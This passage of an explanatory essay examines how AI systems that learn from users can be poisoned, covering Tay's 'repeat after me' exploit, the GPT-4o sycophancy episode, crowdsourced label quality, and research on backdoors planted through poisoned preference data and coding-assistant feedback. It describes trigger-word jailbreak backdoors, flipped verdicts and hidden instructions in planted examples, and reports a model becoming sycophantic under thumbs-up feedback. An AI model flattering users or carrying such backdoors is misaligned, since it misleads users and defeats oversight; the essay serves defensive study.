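# Trustworthy data from human users: poisoned contributions and the authorisation of trusted sources in AI systems that learn

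## How AI systems learn from their users

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Some systems continue training after release, using new examples from their users. For example, a doctor might correct a label, a chatbot user might press a thumbs-down button, or a hospital might train a shared model on its own patients' data and send back the result. Anything a person or institution supplies that can change the model is a contribution, and whoever supplies it is the contributor. Contributions can improve the model, but they also give contributors some influence over how it treats everyone else, so the operator (the organisation that runs the system) has to decide whom to learn from.

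### Tay

An early and well-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in Snopes, 2016). According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), the bot posted more than 95,000 tweets within 16 hours, many of them abusive, and Microsoft then suspended the account. A week later Tay came back by accident, got stuck in a loop that flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, and stopped posting again (Fortune, 2016).

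It is fairly clear what users did to Tay. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reviewed the threads about the bot on the message board 4chan. The first thread opened at 11:00 on launch day, and for some hours people baited the bot more or less at random, without much lasting effect. At about 16:50 someone found that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later another user posted instructions, after which anyone could make the bot publish any sentence. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) also traced many of the worst tweets to this command.

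It is less clear what Tay learned from its users. Microsoft had built it from public data and text written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, and might retain anonymised conversations for up to a year, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. Microsoft also told the press that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). Neither the retention policy nor this statement establishes that one afternoon's abuse had changed the model by the evening. In its apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, but did not identify the vulnerability or describe anything Tay had learned.

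The usual account is that Tay also learned from the trolls. IEEE Spectrum wrote that Tay "internalized" some of their language and repeated it unprompted. PromptRiskDB, in an entry copied from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, likewise says that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset. The usual example is Tay's reply to a user who asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism", though nobody had told it to repeat that. But a model trained on a large public corpus could garble a sentence this way without any help from trolls, which is how the blog Exploring Possibility Space explains the reply. The blogger had at first claimed that the repeated phrases entered Tay's language system. He withdrew the claim after searching for later reuse and finding none, though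 he had no access to the code and admits he may be wrong. Users certainly made Tay say vile things, but it is unknown whether they also trained it to do so.

The same blog quotes a developer whose own chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. Using the logs, he traced its new anti-Asian remarks to one particularly vitriolic person. Months later, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks. This is an anecdote from an internet forum, but unlike the Tay story, it describes a log that ties the behaviour to a contributor and a change that outlasted the conversation.

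### Four routes from user to model

AI systems learn from users most directly when users label items or correct existing labels and the operator retrains the system on the results. For example, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) labels an item, a user who disagrees gives it a different label, and the operator retrains the classifier on the corrected items. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) describes and simulates this process for office staff who handle emails or news articles. Only the staff who receive the documents can contribute labels. The system stores each document with its new label and the identity of the person who gave it. These corrections have no effect until the next retraining, which changes how the classifier sorts everyone's documents. Each document goes to only one person, so the operator cannot check that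 person's label against other people's.

Preference feedback is a judgement that one answer is better than another, or that a single answer is good or bad, which a developer uses as a training signal. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers can collect it, so anyone with an account can contribute training data. The operator stores the question, the answer and the verdict. The developer then commonly trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these verdicts, and adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. When the developer releases the retrained chatbot, its answers change for all users, even on questions that nobody rated, because the reward model generalises from the rated ones. A hostile user can attack a model through ratings alone, and researchers have measured how well such attacks work.

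In federated learning each institution trains on its own data and sends only model updates to be combined. A central server sends the current model to, say, ten hospitals. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own patients and returns the resulting change in the parameters. In the basic scheme the server takes a weighted average:

new parameters = old parameters + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change that hospital k sends, nₖ is the number of records it trained on, and n is the total number of records over all hospitals. Only enrolled institutions can send updates. Patient records stay at the hospitals, and the server receives only the updates, which it need not keep. The model changes for all the hospitals at once at the end of every round. Ten hospitals of equal size each have a tenth of the influence if their updates are of ordinary size, but plain averaging does not limit that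 size. A hospital that multiplies its update by ten cancels the division by ten and moves the shared model as far as it would have if it had trained alone.

Stored conversations are the widest route, because anyone who talks to a chatbot can add to them. The operator keeps the text and may use it months later to train a new model, which then serves people who had no part in the conversation. For example, Anthropic (2025) says it may use chats and coding sessions from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to improve its chatbot, Claude, if they allow it. It then keeps this data for five years, as it does with feedback that users send. According to the same notice, the 30-day retention period still applies to people who decline, and Anthropic does not use conversations that users delete in future training.

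Anthropic presents training on chats as the user's choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic used to train on chats only if the user had switched the setting on, and that under the new terms it may do so unless the user switches it off. Wheeler adds that the company may still process content that users report through the feedback buttons after opting out, although processing does not necessarily mean training. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracking service, has since logged a new version of the privacy policy, effective 10 September 2026, with expanded disclosures for residents of Korea.

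### One correction, from click to changed behaviour

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort incoming referral letters into "routine" and "urgent", and runs the loop that Lockhart and colleagues describe. A nurse opens a letter marked routine and thinks it is urgent.

1. The nurse clicks "urgent". At this point the system can check that the account really belongs to the nurse (authentication) and that nurses may correct this kind of label (authorisation), for instance against a professional credential.
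2. The system writes a record with the letter, the old label, the new label, the account and the time. The check here is on the record itself. If the account name is missing, or if someone can edit the entry afterwards, nobody will be able to trace a bad correction later.
3. The correction waits with others for the next retraining. A second clinician can reread a sample of the waiting corrections, and the operator can compare this one with the nurse's earlier ones or look for a sudden burst from one account.
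4. The operator selects what goes into training. It can drop a doubtful correction, give it less weight, or cap the number it accepts from any one person.
5. Retraining shifts the parameters. The operator can then run the old and the new model on a reference set, a small collection of letters whose labels it has checked and trusts, and refuse the new model if it does worse.
6. The new model goes live. The next letter that resembles the first one comes up as urgent, whichever clinic sent it. The operator can watch for odd shifts in the share of urgent letters, and can go back to the old version.

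Until step 5, the operator can easily discard the nurse's correction. After that, the correction no longer exists separately inside the model, and the operator can remove its effect only by retraining the model or restoring an older copy. This is why the delay between a contribution and the resulting change to the model matters so much. A bot that learns while it talks has no such delay, which leaves no time for most of the checks above.

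### Poisoning, and inputs that only mislead

Data poisoning means supplying training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wishes. If the nurse misreads a letter and labels it wrongly, the label may do the same damage, but it is a mistake and not poisoning. MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, notes that poisoning may or may not involve changing labels, and that the planted fault can lie dormant until a particular input triggers it. Poisoning that uses only the ratings or corrections open to any user is called feedback poisoning.

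A user can also mislead a finished model without changing its parameters. Someone who talks a chatbot into a rude answer has altered only the text the model is responding to, and the effect ends with the conversation. As far as anyone has documented, Tay's "repeat after me" worked this way. The effect can last longer in assistants that keep notes between conversations. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attackers who get instructions into this memory, which then affect the assistant's behaviour in later sessions. The parameters still don't change, and an operator can end the effect by deleting the memory entry. Poisoned training data leaves no such entry to delete from the finished model, and it affects everyone who uses the model.

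A defence can only be judged against a specified attacker. A threat model is a description of what that attacker wants, knows and can change. Wondimu, Visser and Buche (2022) adopt an existing three-part scheme in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a review of systems that train with people in the loop.

The attack surface is every point on the path from input to output and action where an attacker could interfere. Capabilities are what the attacker can do at those points. During training, an attacker might inject new data, modify data already collected, or corrupt the learning procedure itself. An ordinary user can usually only inject data, because modifying it requires access to the database. The scheme also separates white-box attackers, who know the model's internals, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs. Goals range from lowering the model's confidence, to causing errors of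 any kind, to forcing a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs. In the referral example, an attacker who wants one clinic's patients to jump the queue has a goal of this last kind. Such an attack is hard to spot because the classifier's overall accuracy may barely change.

Wondimu and colleagues also suggest that engaging users in model building helps to prevent attacks, because users can validate inputs and intermediate results. This holds when the user is honest and competent, but it gives a malicious user control over model building. A threat model for a system that learns from people must therefore include those people as possible attackers.

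### Why operators want the data anyway

An operator could avoid all this by never training on what users send. The argument for training on it is that users notice things the model misses, and Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure how much. They took 500 hard questions, mostly in mathematics and programming, with good answers from a strong language model. Another model then planted four kinds of error in each answer, one at a time, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety-critical detail, which produced 2,000 flawed answers. They then asked a model to improve each flawed answer, once with simulated user feedback about the error and once without.

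A large model repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. A small model improved far more, from under half to about four in five (the figures in the paper's text and table differ slightly). On 1,000 cases with feedback from real conversations, such as a user's reply correcting the chatbot, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

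Much of this is unsurprising, since the feedback in the main experiment included how to fix the error. Weaker feedback, closer to a thumbs-down, indicated only that something was wrong, and it still added about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. Even so, the title overstates the result, because the large model found most of the planted errors unaided. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models. They revised answers on the spot, and they only speculate that feedback carries information absent from the model's parameters. The figures for real conversations are even less reliable, because the automatic check on whether a problem had gone away agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

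Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether a strong model could recognise good corrections. They took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked the strong model to choose between that revision and the one made without feedback. When the large model had written the revisions, the judge chose the corrected one in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. The researchers attribute earlier findings that user feedback was unhelpful to the use of such judges. An operator who asks a language model whether users' contributions improve an answer may well have the same problem, and reject good corrections where the model most needed a person to make them.

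## Mistaken, dissenting and hostile contributors

Suppose the hospital's classifier marks a referral letter as urgent and somebody changes the label to "routine". The patient needed care quickly, so the correction is wrong. This could have happened in several ways.

A tired nurse may have hit the wrong button. Her errors are random, so they will fall on all sorts of letters. Another nurse may believe that a brief loss of vision can always wait for the eye clinic. She consistently confuses two categories, so she gets every such letter wrong and nearly everything else right. A temporary worker who earns a fixed sum per letter may click "routine" every time, because most letters are routine and reading them takes longer. A manager who thinks the model calls too many letters urgent may exaggerate, marking borderline letters as routine to make it call fewer urgent, even though he doubts some of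 those labels. A saboteur may mislabel letters to make one clinic's patients wait, either alone or with colleagues who make the same change.

When an operator averages ratings, people can pull the result towards their own view by exaggerating. Suppose three people rate an answer 4 out of 10 and a fourth thinks it deserves 6. If the fourth person rates honestly, the average is 4.5. If they give it a 10, the average is 5.5, much closer to what they wanted. The operator then has a rating that nobody believes, though the person who gave it may mean no harm.

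### Skill and intention

Kurve, Miller and Kesidis (2013), in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention*, describe each contributor by skill and intention separately. Skill is a number d on the same scale as the difficulty δ of a task. Intention is either honest or adversarial. The probability that the contributor can solve the task is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(d − δ)))

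where a sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. Honest contributors give the right answer if they can solve the task, and otherwise guess among the K possible answers. A "simple" adversary who can solve the task picks one of the wrong answers, and otherwise guesses too. This gives

P(right answer | honest) = s + (1 − s)/K

P(right answer | simple adversary) = (1 − s)/K

With two labels and s = 0.8, the honest contributor is right 90% of the time and the adversary 10%. When s is close to zero, both are right about half the time. An incompetent adversary therefore does the same damage as a lazy worker who guesses, and nobody could use their labels to tell them apart.

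A single wrong label is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose 95 contributors in 100 are honest, five are adversaries and all have s = 0.8, so that honest people give a wrong label 10% of the time and adversaries 90%. Honest people then still produce about two thirds of the wrong labels (0.95 × 0.1 against 0.05 × 0.9). If the same person is wrong three times out of three, the odds are about 38 to 1 that they are an adversary. But this calculation assumes that honest mistakes are random. The nurse with the fixed belief about loss of vision would also be wrong three times out of three on those letters, and the formulas don't account for honest people who consistently make the same mistake.

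Kurve and colleagues also define a more sophisticated adversary, who answers easy tasks correctly and lies only on harder ones. If the operator's test questions are easy, this person passes them all. The researchers ran experiments only on the simpler kind of adversary.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a heart specialist labels a letter urgent and nine general practitioners label it routine. A majority vote would reject her label, and a system that scores people by how often they agree with others would also lower her score.

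Whether she ought to win depends on how accurate she and the generalists are. Suppose both labels are equally likely beforehand, she is right about such letters 95% of the time, and the generalists err independently. The odds are then about 3 to 1 in her favour if each generalist is right 55% of the time, but about 2 to 1 against her if each is right 60% of the time. It is doubtful that their errors are independent, though. Nine doctors who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistakes, in which case their nine votes are little more evidence than one.

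Kurve and colleagues call this problem "tyranny of the masses". One of their methods gives more weight to contributors who agree with each other on most tasks, assuming that skilled people converge while unskilled people answer arbitrarily. This can help a skilled minority, but not a lone specialist, who has nobody to agree with. The operator would have to learn about her skill in another way, such as from expert-labelled test questions or a credential. Kurve and colleagues also warn that people who did well on earlier tasks may not do well in a new domain, so the nine generalists could have excellent records and still be wrong about the heart.

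A clinician who follows an outdated guideline is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital lowered its threshold for urgent referral last year and one doctor still applies the old one. He is honest, able and consistent, but many of his labels are wrong by the current standard. Several doctors who trained together might make the same mistakes on the same letters and look like a colluding group, when all they need is a copy of the new guideline. If the operator compiled its reference set before the change, the doctors who are up to date will look unreliable instead.

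### Paid annotators and spam

Developers buy many labels from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, where people do short tasks for small payments. Carelessness is the obvious risk, and the natural response is to remove people whose labels look odd.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods of filtering out spammers. Each method ranks people by their labels alone, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked people first. They needed datasets that still contained the spammers earlier researchers had caught, and found two among the 22 they considered. In one, 123 people had judged potentially harmful language, and 19 of them were spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 MTurk workers, 40 of whom were spammers.

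On the MTurk data, no filter sorted spammers from genuine workers more accurately than keeping everyone. On the other dataset, two of the three filters helped slightly, and worked best when they removed 2–4% of people. With every filter, removing more than about 5% moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average.

The filters mostly flag people whose labels differ from everyone else's, but most spammers' labels were statistically similar to the rest. The spammers who did stand out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with the majority more often than an honest person with unusual opinions, so a filter based on agreement can keep the spammer and remove the dissenter. Both datasets concern matters of opinion, so the filters might do better on referral letters, where there is usually a right answer. Some people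 may also have been misclassified as spammers or as honest, because the earlier researchers relied on their own checks and had no admissions to confirm them.

Preference feedback has the same difficulty. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Some of that noise may be honest disagreement, because annotators have different preferences and there is no correct answer to compare their choices with.

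### Machine-written contributions

Paid contributors can now also hand the work to a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, recording keystrokes and pasted text along with the answers. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, compared with over 80% on MTurk. Every participant had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so a high approval rate did little to screen out the suspected users. The researchers based these suspicions on behaviour and had no confirmed cases to check them against.

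They also tried to prevent AI use. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no suspected use. On MTurk they disabled copying and pasting, and data quality fell.

Fully automated respondents seem to be much rarer. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and his co-authors recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They classified 11–16% of respondents on MTurk as automated and at most 1% on every other platform. Most of these behaved more like old scripted bots than like language models. Differences in quality between human respondents were a problem several times larger. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the work and has not let outside researchers examine the detector, which made no errors on 249 pilot surveys.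 The low figures are consistent with Xu and Malkin, who counted people who got help from a chatbot and found no automated agents.

The cause of a bad answer is easy to misidentify. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes criticism of a study that treated failed attention checks on MTurk as a sign of bots, although bored people also fail them.

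Machine-written work can look better than human work. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, researchers asked 161 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts, and a classifier judged about a third of the summaries to be machine-written. In a second experiment with 720 people, asking them directly not to use language models and showing the text as an image cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. The flagged summaries kept more of the important keywords (40%, against 31% for the rest) but were also much more alike. That may suit an operator who only wants good summaries, but not one who wants to learn how people summarise. The researchers warn against treating all use of language models as cheating.

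Multiple-choice answers have no writing style that could reveal copying from a language model. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that workers who copy from similar models will agree with each other, so their answers look reliable. These workers look like colluders although they have never been in contact. The paper proposes having a model answer the same questions and crediting workers only for agreement that the model's answers can't explain. In simulations, this worked against workers who copied or guessed some of the time. Catching a worker who works out the real answer and then distorts it may take many checks against known answers.

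Meanwhile researchers are already punishing people on weak evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen answers they believed to be machine-written. The signs they mentioned most were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. About 39% of the 44 rejected such submissions, and the same share blocked the workers. A fast worker may well be careless, but a judgement about style can also hit an honest person who writes smoothly. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in this very survey.)

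### Users who praise harmful answers

Ordinary users are not paid for their feedback, and most have no reason to lie. But they report whether they liked an answer, which may not be what the operator wants to know.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback in two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots. Feedback meant remarks in the conversation, such as "Great job!" or a complaint, rather than button clicks. They hand-labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations, then used a language model to find feedback in larger samples. For each collection, they measured the toxicity of 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000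 random ones.

In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the rest. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to jailbreak the model, or get it to break its own safety rules, and users praised it to encourage it to continue.

The difference was small and the measurement was rough. On the hand-labelled conversations, the automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. In WildChat, the praised prompts had the highest average quality, so praise is not a bad sign in general.

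This user doesn't fit the division into honest and adversarial contributors very well. He is honest and a good judge of whether he got what he asked for. His praise is "wrong" only by the operator's standard. He probably just wants the next answer and may not be thinking about training, so this isn't feedback poisoning. A model that learned from his praise could still learn the behaviour an attacker would have wanted. Liu and colleagues did not test whether that happens.

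They tested whether such feedback makes a model better overall. They first trained two small models, Vicuna-7b and Mistral-7B, towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised. On a benchmark of short questions, Vicuna's score barely changed and Mistral's improved. On longer and harder questions, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral's hardly changed with the LMSYS data and improved a lot with WildChat.

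They then had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers, either with or without seeing the user's complaint, and trained the small models on the results. Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on the short questions and hurt in all four on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because the hard questions come with clear instructions, and a model trained on complaints may learn to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following the instructions closely.

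### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

The best-known case in which user ratings may have worsened a model's behaviour is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and published its explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

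OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, and measures such as their thumbs clicks and preferred answers suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it anyway. If users do favour flattery, the same bias could have shaped the model in training and then helped it pass the user trial.

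OpenAI calls this an "early assessment", and the role of the ratings remains uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company did not report training a version without the thumbs signal or say how much more sycophantic the model had become. In its first statement, which a user copied to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed a focus on "short-term feedback" but also said it already used thumbs clicks to teach its models. It is therefore unclear how new the signal was.

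OpenAI's account involves no attacker. A user who rewards flattery truthfully reports what felt good, but that may be a poor guide to whether the advice was sound. Collecting more ratings wouldn't fix this, because averaging does not remove a preference that most users share.

### Motive or expected harm

An operator who can't tell what motivates contributors might ignore motive and judge them only by the damage they are likely to do. Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) give some support for this in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*. They used 75 cases in which three doctors had labelled mammograms and a biopsy had established the true label, plus 1,057 passages from medical records that non-experts had checked for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They added artificial annotators to both datasets that flipped the true label with a fixed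 probability.

The worst annotator was the one who flipped half the labels. Someone who always answers a yes-or-no question wrongly still provides information, because an operator who notices can reverse the answers, but answers that are right only half the time provide none. The trained model's accuracy fell considerably only when a large proportion of the annotators flipped labels consistently. On this evidence, a careless worker can be worse than a saboteur, and it doesn't matter why the errors were made.

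But those annotators were independent of each other and never changed their behaviour. A saboteur who suspects that the operator is reversing his labels can start telling the truth. He can also behave well for months to earn trust, or mislabel only one clinic's patients. A track record is a reasonable way to predict what a mistaken contributor will do, but a poor way to predict an opponent who knows the operator is relying on it. So I think the case for ignoring motive fails even if expected harm is all that matters, because the operator can't estimate that harm without considering what a contributor might be trying to do.

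Motive also determines the remedy. The nurse who misjudges loss of vision needs training, and the careless worker may need different pay or clearer instructions. A saboteur has to lose access, and someone has to review everything he contributed.

For a single correction, however, the operator can often manage without knowing the motive. Let p be the probability that the correction is right, B the benefit of accepting it if it is right, and H the harm of accepting it if it is wrong. Accepting is worthwhile when

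p × B > (1 − p) × H

Suppose a missed urgent letter does 20 times as much harm as a wasted urgent appointment. A change from routine to urgent then has B = 20 and H = 1, and is worth accepting if p is above about 5%. A change from urgent to routine has B = 1 and H = 20, and needs p above about 95%. The hospital could accept changes to urgent from almost any member of staff and demand strong evidence for changes to routine. But this rule encourages clinics to exaggerate urgency. A clinic that marks all its letters urgent gets most of them accepted, and once the urgent appointments run out, wasting one does far more harm than the rule assumed.

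The harm done by excluding a dissenter also depends on how common the condition is. For common conditions, the hospital loses little by excluding the heart specialist, because many other contributors supply the right label. But she may be the only contributor who recognises a rare condition, and without her corrections the retraining data may contain no correctly labelled example of it. Keeping every contributor avoids that loss but also keeps the saboteur, who puts patients at risk. For rare conditions, the hospital could hold a disputed correction until a second specialist has read the letter. This takes expert time and delays the correction, but the second specialist only has to judge the letter, not the first specialist's motives.

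## Poisoning through ordinary user feedback

A nurse who relabels a referral letter tells the system exactly what it should have answered. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers has much less power, because they can ask whatever they like but can only approve or disapprove of what the model writes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers have widely regarded training on such ratings as low-risk: honest users should outnumber dishonest ones, preference training seemed to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and users can't write the training examples themselves.

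The researchers, most of them at MIT, showed that a person who can only write prompts and rate responses can change what a model tells other users, although the effect was strong in only some of their tests. Most earlier studies gave the attacker more power.

### Annotators who lie

The attacker in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is a paid annotator, who writes prompts for a developer and is supposed to mark the less harmful of two answers to each. The dishonest annotator adds a secret word to every prompt and marks the more harmful answer instead. This is meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. The chatbot should behave safely until somebody types the secret word, and then obey any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by adding the word to some of the comparisons in a public Anthropic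 dataset and swapping which answer was marked as less harmful.

The developer first trains a reward model on the verdicts, and that model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, it identified the safer answer in about 75% of cases. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 comparisons) cut its accuracy to 44% on prompts with the secret word, and poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. On prompts without the word, accuracy did not fall even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

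Corrupting the chatbot itself took about 5% poisoned data, ten times as much. In the last stage of training, the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, without further input from the annotator. The attack needed less poisoned data when the developer made more passes over the data, or when the attacker kept to one topic, such as murder. It also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in that last stage.

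Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, took away the annotator's control over the prompts. Their attacker can only reverse verdicts. The reward model gives each answer x a score R(x), and the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers y to x is

P(y preferred to x) = e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

Training finds the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. A false verdict for y therefore raises y's score, lowers x's, and shifts the scores of similar answers. An attacker who wants to promote a particular answer can reverse the comparisons that most resemble it. Wu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate method that calculates which verdicts to reverse, but neither method was best in every case.

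In their experiment on the safety training of a language model, attacks that reversed 0.3% of the verdicts succeeded nearly every time. Many attacks in other areas, including simulated robots, video games and recommendations, needed 1–10%, and success rates varied widely. They also tried defences that other researchers had designed for other kinds of poisoning, but none gave consistent protection. They add that even a person reading the data can't reliably tell false verdicts from unusual tastes.

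The 0.3% figure depends heavily on the attacker's freedom to choose which verdicts to reverse. In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker sees the whole dataset and reverses the most useful verdicts, whereas a hired annotator judges only the comparisons the platform assigns. Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who see only part of the data.

Other work assumes that the attacker has still more control. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker also supplies the winning answer, which a language model writes to resemble a good reply while praising or criticising a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), the training platform itself reverses the verdicts on a chosen topic. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) is a theoretical study of an attacker who has full knowledge of the training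 environment and tries to impose a chosen behaviour by adding as few comparisons as possible. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) examines a similar problem in which the attacker reverses existing verdicts. These studies help show how fragile a training method is, but they provide little evidence about what a customer could do.

### Attacks from a user's account

Coding assistants were an early case in which researchers considered the customer as a possible attacker. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), short for "feedback data injection", studies how these systems learn from the programmers who use them. An assistant suggests some code, and the programmer accepts, dismisses or corrects it. The operator can collect this reaction if the programmer has agreed to share data. An attacker needs only one or more accounts and a script that produces the reactions.

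A correction gives an attacker much more power than a thumbs-up, because the attacker writes the code that the system will learn from. Besides training the main model on feedback, operators can use it to train the filter that blocks insecure code or the program that ranks suggestions. They can also store a corrected answer and serve it to the next person who asks.

Sun and colleagues attacked two systems they built from published designs. One looks up earlier users' feedback and adds it to the prompt as examples. When they planted examples containing hidden instructions, the system suggested code that ran remote commands, opened malicious web addresses or displayed spam. This attack involved no training, so an operator could undo it by deleting the examples. The other system keeps training on its users' feedback. A small number of crafted samples gave it a backdoor that made it produce vulnerable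 code, advertisements and malicious libraries. The researchers found existing defences ineffective against these attacks.

Users may be able to poison a model through their prompts alone, without rating or correcting anything, because some developers use prompts from real users in the last stage of training. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes such an attack. Chen and colleagues looked for prompts that lead to toxic answers which a reward model wrongly scores as harmless. They searched with a small public model and a stand-in reward model, since a real attacker would not have the developer's own. Each prompt also contained a trigger, such as a politician's name, so that the trained model would become toxic when someone mentioned it. They estimate that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts in a training set of 4,000 to 20,000.

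The attack's strongest result came with 1% of the prompts poisoned, when the average toxicity of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.254 if the prompt contained the name and 0.078 if it did not. The same method gave only 0.179 with 5% poisoned and 0.217 with 50%. On another model, random prompts that mentioned the name raised toxicity more than either of the researchers' crafted attacks. These results are too noisy to show how much poisoned data such an attack needs. Another limitation is that the reward models were ready-made classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, which are cruder than a reward model trained on human preferences.

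### Rewarding a false answer

Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write prompts and rate the model's answers, but not write or edit the answers. Suppose the attacker wants a model to treat an invented animal called a wag as real. If the attacker asks what a wag is, the model replies that it knows of no such animal, so the attacker has no false answer to reward. If the attacker tells the model to say that wags live in African jungles, it will do so, but rewarding that answer changes the model very little because it was already certain to give it.

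The attacker uses a prompt between these two, which makes the model about equally likely to give the true or the false answer. The attacker approves the false answer when it comes up and can disapprove of the true one. The operator later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's.

It isn't hard to see why an even chance works best. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer to the attacker's prompt. The attacker gets something to reward in a fraction p of attempts. Each reward raises the model's internal score for that answer, but in a simple two-answer model the push is proportional to 1 − p, since the probability has less room to rise the higher it already is. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

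p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is one half, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%.

Models do comply with such prompts. In five trials of 30 samples each, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time on average. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, gave it about 47% of the time. Zephyr-7B, the open model used for the main results, included the false statement in 68% of its answers, though sometimes with other text around it.

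This only makes the model more likely to give the false answer to a very artificial prompt. For the attack to matter, the same must happen when people ask ordinary questions. In a second version, the attacker therefore adds the ordinary question to the end of the artificial prompt, so that the model learns to associate the two.

### The training objectives

The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that adjusts a chatbot directly on approvals and disapprovals, without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a fixed copy from before training, called the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, define

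r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

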